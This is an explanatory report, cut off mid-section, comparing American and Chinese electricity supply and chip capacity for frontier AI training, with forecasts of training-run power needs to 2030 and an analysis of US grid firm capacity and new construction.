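# American and Chinese Electricity and Computing Power for Frontier AI Training

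## What is being claimed about power and the AI race?

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Companies carry it out in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months and use enormous amounts of electricity. The United States and China lead the field, and people in the industry often describe their rivalry as a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but it usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. American companies own far more of the advanced chips, while China generates far more electricity and builds power stations much faster. People disagree about which advantage will matter more.

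The participants think a great deal depends on the answer. In its policy statement *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, because powerful AI could be used for repression and could change the balance of power among nations.

### The case that power favours China

In September 2025 OpenAI named the American disadvantage the "electron gap". Its policy blueprint *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) bases the phrase on China's having added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of the 1,251 GW that the whole United States had. A gigawatt is a rate of supplying or using electricity, and OpenAI estimates that one is roughly enough for a small American city. According to a post on OpenAI's website, the United States added 51 GW in 2024, about an eighth as much as China.

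On 27 October Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House asking for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that China was treating capacity "as the foundation of industrial competitiveness" (quoted in Utility Dive). OpenAI had a stake in the request, since its own data centres would use some of that capacity.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, called electrical power the limiting factor for AI. The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk as key to AI race* reports that he also predicted that very soon "we will be producing more chips than we can turn on – except for China". On a podcast, investingLive reported, he suggested that China could reach about three times American electricity output in 2026.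 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, gave a smaller multiple in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He likened AI to a five-layer cake with energy at the bottom, and said that in that layer "China has twice the amount of energy we have as a nation".

The newsletter ruima (2025) paraphrased Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, as saying that "short on power" had become a more accurate description than "short on GPUs", the graphics processing units on which most AI runs. The World Economic Forum (2026) wrote that he had acknowledged that clusters of these chips were sitting idle for lack of electricity. Chris Wood of the bank Jefferies told Fortune (2026) that China had practically unlimited cheap energy while the United States had a "massive energy bottleneck". The same article cited a Goldman Sachs estimate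 that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Rui Ma, who had toured China's AI hubs, told followers that people there took energy for granted and saw it as a "solved problem".

The reasoning behind these remarks is that chips are useless without power and China is adding power fastest. *The next phase of the AI race may well be about power*, an opinion article in Mint, concludes that the bottleneck will move from chips to electricity and that the advantage will move with it. That follows only if China has enough chips to use the power. Musk's exception for China would be true if China had plenty of power, but also if it had few chips.

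### American supply can keep up

People who doubt the power argument make three claims, and some accept one but reject another. The broadest is that the United States has enough electricity for frontier training or can get it.

On 17 December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". The essay first appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Posts in the newsletter give their writers' views and not necessarily the organisation's. In a July 2026 guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky wrote that American power supply would "probably" keep up with data centres.

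The first argument is that American electricity generation has not grown for decades because customers did not need more power. Demand did not grow either, and the price of electricity after inflation stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2024. The long pause in building is therefore not evidence that the country has lost the ability to supply more.

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power, even at a premium. A rough calculation supports this. One GW drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), which costs about $1.75 billion at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of the price range in Ostrovsky's data. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu Yanan, 2026), a survey of the American power bottleneck for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Huang's estimate that each quarter of delay to a 1 GW data centre loses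 about $10 billion in revenue, or $40 billion a year. Huang sells the chips and has reason to quote a high number, but even if the true figure were half as large, the electricity would cost less than a tenth of the revenue.

Ostrovsky then lists ways to get the power. Gas turbines are quick to install. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt (0.14 GW) data centre online in 122 days. Solar can contribute, though today's batteries run down after a few hours. Data centres could also cut their use when the grid is under strain. If they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, the existing grid could free 76 GW for them. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

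Training one frontier model could take 10 GW by 2030, more than the largest American power plant can produce (about 7 GW). Companies could spread the work over several data centres and join them with fibre-optic cable.

Flat prices up to 2024 are weak evidence about a surge that came later. Ostrovsky also reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. The cost argument is stronger, but it only shows that buyers are willing to pay for power, and they may still have to wait years for a turbine.

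Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that meeting the new demand would take 10% to 20% more American natural gas production, that the country is technically able to deliver this, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. An earlier Epoch AI study of a hypothetical national training project, an AI counterpart to the Manhattan Project, judged that the project would initially be limited by chips rather than power.

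Against them, *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls electricity "already a bottleneck" for American data centres. Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, looks further ahead in *AI is going to run out of power*, starting from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold rise would mean 500 GW by 2035, which would use about 4,380 TWh if run all year, more than all American customers now buy. Nobody knows whether growth will last that long, but the calculation does show that "probably" is an answer for this decade, and that a supporter of the claim could accept it and still worry about the next.

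### Companies can build their own plants

If the public grid is too slow to supply power, a company can generate electricity on its own side of the utility meter, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Some of these sites also have a grid connection, while off-grid sites have no working one. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect more than half of each year's new American data centres to rely on behind-the-meter power by 2028. Earlier in the same debate, SemiAnalysis explained the trend by arguing that computing earns companies so much per megawatt that they will pay more to get power sooner.

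Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect so many private power plants because they are pessimistic about the grid, but the case for data centres supplying their own power does not depend on that pessimism. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* supports the idea as a matter of fairness to other customers, arguing that data centres should "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay for the infrastructure so that households do not.

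404 Media objected that filling a warehouse with chips is easy, while power plants and transmission lines take years to build and cost billions more than the data centres. The claim about cost fits poorly with the arithmetic above, at least if "data centre" includes the chips, but the claim about time is much harder to rebut.

### China lacks the chips to use its surplus

The remaining claim is that China leads in electricity but that this does not matter much yet. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that the American advantage is total computing capacity, meaning far more chips and better ones. It also expected Chinese models to match American ones in capability within the year, so even on this view a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models. RAND's point was that the country with more computing power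 can use AI on a larger scale.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15% and supposes that the state could gather most of that, 10% of the world total, into one project. It puts the leading American company's share at 15% to 20%. These figures imply only a modest American lead, which would shrink or vanish if China obtained more chips than the paper assumes.

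So far the evidence from China fits the claim. Cheap power should let Chinese firms run larger numbers of weaker domestic chips, but The Daily Star reported, citing the research firm Bernstein, that China has lagged the United States in building data centres and bringing computing power online. According to the ruima newsletter, America lacks power, while China lacks efficient ways to turn it into computing.

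### Power, energy and capacity

Much of the disagreement comes from figures that look alike but measure different things. Power is the rate at which energy is used. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh of energy.

A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at any moment under its rated conditions. Its capacity factor is the share of that maximum it produces over a year. OpenAI compares nameplate capacity when it sets 429 GW against 51 GW.

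Demand also has two measures, the average over a year and the peak, which is the highest draw at any one time. Webster and Willey put American demand at 3,805 TWh in 2021, an average of about 434 GW, or roughly a third of the 1,251 GW of capacity in OpenAI's blueprint. The rest of that capacity either meets demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings or belongs to plants that cannot run on command.

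Grid planners therefore care about firm capacity, the part they can count on when demand is highest. The reserve margin is the percentage by which firm capacity exceeds expected peak demand, so a region with 115 GW of firm capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15%. Firm capacity can be far below nameplate capacity. Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026), an analysis of official data by a little-known site, counts only 7 GW of the 86 GW that American developers planned for 2026 as able to run at night. That count is too strict, since wind turbines also run at night and batteries can store solar power for the evening, but the firm total is still well below 86 GW.

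A data centre's power can mean its IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. Announcements often don't specify which figure they give. Ostrovsky says less than half of the power at an AI data centre reaches the AI chips, and one of Epoch AI's estimates is about 40%. An off-grid campus for OpenAI in Texas, which SemiAnalysis described as about to open, has 1.4 GW of IT capacity and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW of nameplate generation. The difference presumably covers cooling, losses and spare engines.

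Training also uses only part of the electricity. Some goes to inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests, and companies spend many times more computation on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* compares training to an industrial process that never switches off, with thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Inference rises and falls with customer demand. Nadella's complaint was about capacity that Microsoft could sell, so it is little evidence of whether any company has had to shrink a training run.

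Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Comparing countries by number of chips would miss this difference in performance.

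### A gigawatt of solar and a gigawatt of gas

Suppose one country builds a solar farm and another a gas plant, each with 1 GW of nameplate capacity. The capacity factors below are realistic round figures for such plants.

| | Solar farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Capacity factor | 25% | 60% |
| Energy in a year | 2.2 TWh | 5.3 TWh |
| Output at a peak after sunset | 0 | about 0.9 GW |

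Unlike the solar farm, the gas plant could also generate more if a data centre needed more power. If the first country builds 4 GW of solar and the second builds 2 GW of gas, the first has twice the nameplate capacity but generates less energy per year (8.8 TWh against 10.5). On a winter evening, the solar supplies nothing, while the gas can supply 1.8 GW. Batteries would narrow that last difference, and solar is worth much more where demand peaks on sunny afternoons.

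This matters for the electron gap because much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which run at lower rates than fossil-fuel plants, according to The Business Times. China's additions are very large on any measure, but an eightfold lead in nameplate capacity does not give it an eightfold lead in electricity. American totals need to be discounted for the same reason.

### Three questions in one

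Whether a country has enough electricity in total depends on its energy supply and demand over a year. The United States almost certainly has enough at present, since AI uses only a few percent of annual consumption. Huang's remark, OpenAI's comparison and Horton's warning about 2035 are all about national totals.

Whether a company can get 1 GW at a particular site by a particular month is a separate question from national supply. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* that the shortage is of "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time". Large transformers take two to four years to arrive and waits for gas turbines have stretched towards seven, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, while a data centre can be built much faster. Nadella's idle chips are an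 example of this local shortage. The case for private plants is also about local supply, since a private plant can save a company years even though it adds nothing to a national surplus.

A country's computing capacity is limited by its chips or its power, whichever runs out first. Let N be the number of H100-equivalents the country owns, P the power available for them, and p the power each one needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The number it can run is the smaller of N and P ÷ p. As an invented example, suppose p is 1 kilowatt, country A owns 10 million H100-equivalents and has 8 GW for them, and country B owns 2 million and has 20 GW. A runs 8 million and leaves 2 million idle, while B runs all 2 million and has 18 GW to spare. A's executives would be right to complain about power, even though A has four times B's computing capacity. Doubling B's chips would double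 its capacity, but doubling its electricity would not increase it.

The shortage Nadella describes is therefore compatible with an American lead, and China can have a real power surplus that goes unused. But the power required by the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 1.8 times a year. The chips' total computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while the energy efficiency of the hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Musk's prediction depends on American power supply failing to keep up with that growth. Even if it does fail, China would benefit only if it could also obtain the chips.

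## How much electricity does frontier AI training need?

In 2025 the largest training runs each drew between 0.1 and 0.15 GW. If recent trends hold, the largest run of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body whose members are mostly electricity companies. The top of that range is more than twice what the largest American power station can produce. Such estimates start from the number of chips in a run.

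### From chips to gigawatts

Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Grok 3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI trained it on at least 100,000 H100s, probably for about 120 days. An H100 can in principle perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, the number format that most developers then used, so in 120 days the whole cluster could have performed about 10²⁷. It managed about 40% of that, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. EPRI puts the usual share at 30% to 40%. In general:

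> number of chips = operations needed ÷ (operations per second per chip × share achieved × seconds of training)

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts and its successor, the B200, at 1,000 watts. A whole site needs more power than its chips alone. Epoch AI worked out how much more from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems and two outside estimates of the overhead at large data centres. The table applies its multipliers to a run on 400,000 chips of 1,000 watts each.

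| What draws the power | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chips | | 0.40 GW |
| Ordinary processors, storage and links in the same servers | 1.53 | 0.61 GW |
| Network switches and management computers (total IT power) | 1.14 | 0.70 GW |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses (total facility power) | 1.4 | 0.98 GW |

The three multipliers have a product of 2.44, so the chips account for only about 40% of the total. For Grok 3's 100,000 H100s, the same method gives 0.17 GW, while EPRI estimated 0.15 GW for that site. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW for 400,000 chips of the B200's generation at Abilene, Texas, and the method gives about the same figure if each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Cooling is the least certain of the multipliers. Epoch AI uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for hyperscalers, and with that value the site in the table would need 0.84 GW.

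The site would use 2.3 TWh if it ran at 0.98 GW for 100 days (2,400 hours), or 1.9 TWh at a more realistic average of 80% of that peak. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). One such run would therefore use about 1% as much electricity as all American data centres used that year.

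The demand continues after the 100 days. A cluster of this size costs billions of dollars, so its owner moves it to other work when a run ends, and the local utility has to plan for 1 GW all year.

### The forecast to 2030

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI supercomputer in January 2019 was Summit, an American government machine with a power capacity of 13 megawatts (0.013 GW). OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and Grok 3 needed about seven times as much. Since 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs has multiplied by about 4.2 each year, while their power has multiplied by only about 2.2.

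Two changes account for the difference. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, and developers have let their runs go on longer, so that fewer chips can do the same work. EPRI expresses this as a simple division:

> growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, energy efficiency by 1.4 and the length of training runs by 1.26, so the power needed grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27 a year, close to the growth that EPRI measured directly.

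EPRI assumed that chip efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year through 2030. The lower value is the average of two historical rates, 26% a year across 47 processors released since 2010 and 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. The higher value adds a further doubling of efficiency over five years as developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which need less work per operation.

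Run length is the factor EPRI expects to change most. Runs have been lengthening by 26% to 50% a year, and many now last about 100 days. At the lower rate, they would reach about 400 days in five or six years. An earlier analysis that EPRI cites found that a run longer than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, since a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first with a better model. Companies that release a new model every few months have reason to keep runs much shorter than that. EPRI therefore expects runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year.

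| Yearly growth factor | Recent years | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Chip efficiency | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Run length | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Power | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

EPRI also ran a simulation that drew random values for the factors, with compute growing 3.6 to 4.9 times a year. Power grew 2.6 times a year in the central result and between 2.2 and 2.9 times a year in four-fifths of the results. Starting from about 0.1 GW in early 2025, that gives 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The starting date matters a good deal because growth is so fast. Five full years at these rates would give 5 to 21 GW, so the published 2030 range corresponds to slightly less than five years of growth.

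The range covers different speeds at which the trends might continue, but not the chance that a trend breaks. EPRI describes how that could happen. The factors in the formula affect each other, so companies that cannot lengthen their training runs might accept slower growth in compute instead of buying more chips. Power would then grow at about the old rate of 2.2, so EPRI also presents that rate as a more cautious forecast.

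Money also limits growth. The cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year, and xAI's first cluster in Memphis cost an estimated $7 billion. At that rate, one cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years. EPRI writes that growth of four times a year must slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

Better methods could also reduce the need for compute. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched some American models with about a tenth of the training compute. Companies have also begun to get better answers by letting a model work longer on each request, which moves some of the load from training to inference. EPRI doubts that either change will slow the growth of training much. After DeepSeek's release every large American cloud company raised its planned spending, and models that reason at length also improve with more training.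 EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and it leaves open whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Developers seldom disclose the chips used in a particular training run, but outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and building permits. On 6 November 2026 the largest AI data centre was a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80% of these data centre estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true order of the top three could easily be different.

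At EPRI's growth rates, the largest single training run would need 0.4 to 0.7 GW of facility power in November 2026. Epoch AI's usual multipliers for estimating facility power give about 1.2 GW for New Carlisle and 1.3 GW for Colossus 2. The biggest sites could therefore already power a larger run than the forecast implies, if their owners used them for nothing else.

A single training run probably doesn't use the full power of a large site. Epoch AI lists xAI (now called SpaceXAI), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and a large site can also run inference or many small experiments at once. Site sizes show that the forecast is not too high for 2026, but not that any run has reached a gigawatt.

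Power at the sites has grown at about the rate EPRI predicted for training runs. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt has improved by a little over 40% a year, in line with the chip efficiency gain in EPRI's formula.

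Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, now under construction, to reach 2.263 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That would be enough for a training run above EPRI's range for that year. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027. No single site on Epoch AI's list comes close to 5 GW, and Anthropic expected to need several sites linked by a network.

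### How much of the load is training?

A single frontier training run accounts for a small share of AI's total power use. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, which is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5 to account for servers and cooling. Actual use is lower because some chips were still awaiting installation and few run at full power all the time. In late 2025, the 13 big American data centres that Epoch AI was tracking had about 15% of all the computing capacity delivered.

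EPRI's forecast for the whole American AI industry is more than 50 GW by 2030. It began with an estimate of 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and tried several growth rates:

| Assumption about growth | Yearly growth | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed by installed Nvidia chips keeps its recent trend | 64% | 60 GW |
| Chip makers expand production aggressively | 70% | 70 GW |
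| Hyperscalers keep raising investment as in 2025 | 40% | 50 GW |
| Investment growth falls to Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast | 5% | 30 GW |

The starting point now looks low. If half of the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had up to 15 GW. Four years of growth at 64% a year would take that past 100 GW, which is also Ostrovsky's figure for 2030 if current trends continue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, repeats a RAND estimate of up to 327 GW worldwide. Forecasts that compound different baselines for five years can easily differ by a factor of three or more, so none of these totals deserves much confidence.

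Training, inference and experiments each take roughly a third of the load, according to Epoch AI. Company figures differ from this. OpenAI projected that in 2024 it would spend $3 billion on computing to train models, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. Google reported in 2022 that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy and training 40%. In the same year, Facebook reported that 70% went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. The Google and Facebook figures predate the current generation of chatbots. The split will also depend on how heavily people use AI agents, which need far more computation per task than a chatbot.

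The final training run of a flagship model uses only part of the computing that goes into research and development. Ostrovsky gives figures for OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and the share is less than a quarter at each.

The split between training and inference can be used to check EPRI's range for the largest training run in 2030. If the United States had 50 GW of AI capacity and used a third of it for training, all its developers would share about 17 GW, and a 16 GW run would leave almost nothing for other developers' training. Either total capacity will be far above 50 GW by then, or the largest run will be nearer the bottom of the range. Inference is easier to power than training because a company can answer requests from many smaller data centres and shift some requests to wherever power is available. A training run has traditionally needed all its electricity in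 one place.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A company can avoid needing so much power in one place by splitting the run across several data centres. Each one holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites regularly combine their changes and continue from the same updated copy. The total power stays about the same, but each site needs only its share. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would average about 0.8 GW per site, less than New Carlisle already draws.

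Training one model across distant sites requires links with enormous capacity, and the company may have to pay for new fibre along the whole route. A hypothetical model might have one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. If the sites send each change as a 16-bit number, one full set of changes is 16 trillion bits. A link carrying 10 trillion bits a second would take 1.6 seconds to send it, while light takes only about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through glass fibre, so limited capacity causes far more of the delay than distance does. The delay is small if the sites exchange changes after every minute of computing, but if they do so after every two seconds, the chips spend nearly half their time waiting. Chips within one building exchange data far more often than this, so a developer keeps the closely connected work inside each site.

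Google has already split training across sites on a smaller scale. It trained its Gemini models in several data centres in different metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Splitting training eases power constraints more when the sites are far apart. Two sites 20 miles apart each need a smaller grid connection than a single site would, but they probably still buy from the same utility and draw on the same power plants. Sites in different regions can use spare capacity on separate grids.

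Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training runs across distant sites, and the campuses now under construction fit that prediction. A single site is simpler to run, and EPRI suggests developers have not yet run out of places with good grid connections. Splitting a run also does not lower the cost of the chips, which could stop training from growing even if power were plentiful.

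### Earlier forecasts that failed

People have predicted a surge in electricity demand from computers before and been badly wrong. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. In 2023 all American data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity.

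Lovins thinks the same thing could be happening again, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. American grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, while forecasts rose sharply. He points to Texas, where the grid operator had received requests to connect 99 GW of new loads by February 2025, up from 41 GW a year earlier. He argues that many of the proposed data centres will never be built and that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. Koomey and Masanet argue more generally, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour.

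His figure for efficiency is about right. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and chips improve by 26% to 40% a year. Together, these make training about four times as efficient each year. But developers have used the savings to train larger models. The power used by the largest training runs doubled every year while efficiency was improving this fast, so efficiency gains alone give no reason to expect demand to level off. Demand would level off if larger models stopped being worth the money.

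Construction since Lovins wrote in May 2025 is also evidence against his view. xAI's largest operating site that month had a capacity of about 0.3 GW. Eighteen months later, the largest sites needed about four times as much. Epoch AI's ranking is better evidence than the Texas requests because developers can file requests for sites they never build, while Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started.

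Lovins was closer to right about national totals. Smith and colleagues found that American data centres used less electricity in 2023 and 2024 than most of the range their laboratory had projected, partly because companies had received fewer AI chips than it had thought. They project that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, and account for 33% of the growth in national demand from 2024 to 2030. Lovins had called a quarter of growth plausible and criticised forecasts of half to three-quarters.

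However, that 33% depends on another forecast, in which all other American demand grows by 24% in six years. If other demand grew by only half as much, data centres would account for about half of the total growth. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres will use between 521 and 843 TWh in 2030. Even the lowest figure is 2.7 times what they used in 2024, although the study does not allow for a collapse in investment or a shortage of grid power.

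## Can the American grid supply it?

The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts the capacity of the country's power plants at 1,281 GW at the end of 2025 and their output that year at 4,429 TWh. That output averages 506 GW, about 40% of capacity. Judged by capacity and average output alone, the grid could supply the forecast AI load several times over.

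Peak demand is much higher than average demand, though. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached a record 759 GW on 29 July 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). Firm capacity is the number to compare with that peak.

PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers 13 states from the mid-Atlantic coast to the Midwest. It rates each type of plant by the share of its capacity that counts as firm. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper funded by OpenAI, lists the ratings. The table applies these ratings to the EIA's national figures.

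| Plant type | Capacity (GW) | Output in 2025 (TWh) | Capacity factor | PJM rating | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 512 | 1,816 | 40% | 78% | 400 |
| Coal | 170 | 753 | 51% | 84% | 143 |
| Nuclear | 99 | 797 | 92% | 95% | 94 |
| Wind | 154 | 464 | 34% | 34% | 52 |
| Solar | 151 | 296 | 22% | 13% | 20 |

These five types have about 710 GW of firm capacity, less than the record peak. The remaining 195 GW or so is mostly hydropower, storage and oil-fired plants. Counting all of it in full would bring the total to 905 GW, 19% above the record, but batteries run down and reservoirs run low, so some of it can't be counted. The 710 GW figure may also be too low for summer, because PJM's ratings reflect the risk of winter storms, and solar panels on a July afternoon produce far more than 13% of their capacity. The national reserve margin in summer is uncertain, but it is far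 below the 60% that the average figures suggest.

### What 50 or 100 GW of constant load would add

EPRI's forecast for American AI in 2030 was more than 50 GW, and current trends would take it to about 100 GW. Suppose that much new load ran constantly and nothing else changed:

| | 2025 | With 50 GW more | With 100 GW more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in a year | 4,429 TWh | 4,867 TWh (+10%) | 5,305 TWh (+20%) |
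| Average demand | 506 GW | 556 GW | 606 GW |
| Peak demand | 759 GW | 809 GW (+7%) | 859 GW (+13%) |
| Margin, if firm capacity is 905 GW | 19% | 12% | 5% |

Existing plants could supply much of the extra energy. If gas plants ran at 50% of capacity instead of 40%, they would produce another 51 GW on average. Coal plants ran at 61% of capacity in 2014 and 42% in 2023, according to CSIS, and at about half in 2025, judging by EIA figures. Returning to the 2014 level would add about 17 GW. Running the plants more would not require new ones, but it would burn a great deal of fuel and wear out old plants.

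None of that helps at peak demand, when the same plants are already running. PJM aims for a reserve margin of about 20%. At that margin, 50 GW of constant load needs 60 GW of new firm capacity, and 100 GW needs 120 GW.

### What developers are building

American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar made up 27.2 GW of this and batteries 15 GW. Gas capacity grew by only about 3.5 GW in the first ten months of the year, according to Greentech Lead's *Renewables and Battery Storage to Deliver 100% of New US Power Capacity*.

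Developers plan to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. They usually fall behind such plans. In mid-2025 they still expected to finish 64 GW that year, according to the EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). They finished 83% of that. At the same rate, they would finish about 71 GW in 2026.

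By PJM's ratings, the solar, wind and gas plants on the 2026 list would add about 15 GW of firm capacity, not counting batteries or the closure of old plants. Batteries are harder to rate because each new one adds less firm capacity as more are built. A four-hour battery is valuable on a grid that runs short for two or three hours after sunset. Once operators have enough batteries for those evenings, the remaining danger is a longer shortage, such as during a cold spell, when another four-hour battery helps little. For this reason, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year but very little firm capacity. They expect a net gain from all sources of barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade.

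At 15 GW a year, the 60 GW of firm capacity needed for 50 GW of AI would take four years to build, and the 120 GW needed for 100 GW would take eight. These estimates hold only if factories, electric cars and households use none of the new capacity.

The plans for 2027 have the same mix. The EIA lists almost 70 GW of new solar for 2026 and 2027 combined. It also projects that battery capacity will grow from 44.6 GW to over 67 GW by the end of March 2027, according to ESS News' *Solar and storage to drive 86 GW US capacity surge in 2026* (2026). Annual national generation would rise by about 160 TWh between 2025 and 2027, with solar supplying 134 TWh of the increase. The total increase is equivalent to an average of 18 GW across all customers.

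The country has built firm capacity much faster than this. According to CSIS, it added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. A similar buildout has begun, but it will arrive late. S&P Global expects 55 to 65 GW of new gas plants to join the grid between 2025 and 2030, about double its earlier forecast, and expects the shortage to be most severe through 2028 and 2029. Part of the delay is due to a queue for turbines.

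The current mix of new capacity also makes the United States depend on China. CSIS observes that China already dominates the world market for solar and storage, and those two technologies make up 79% of the capacity that American developers plan to add in 2026. A trade dispute that cut off Chinese equipment would slow solar and storage projects, which are the quickest to build.

### Getting a connection

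Even where a region has power to spare, a data centre needs wires that can deliver it. A company that wants 500 MW applies to the local utility. Its engineers simulate the network in its most strained hours, with the new site drawing its full load, to find lines and transformers that would overload. They list the upgrades needed to prevent the overloads. The company posts a deposit or a letter of credit, and the utility orders the equipment and starts work.

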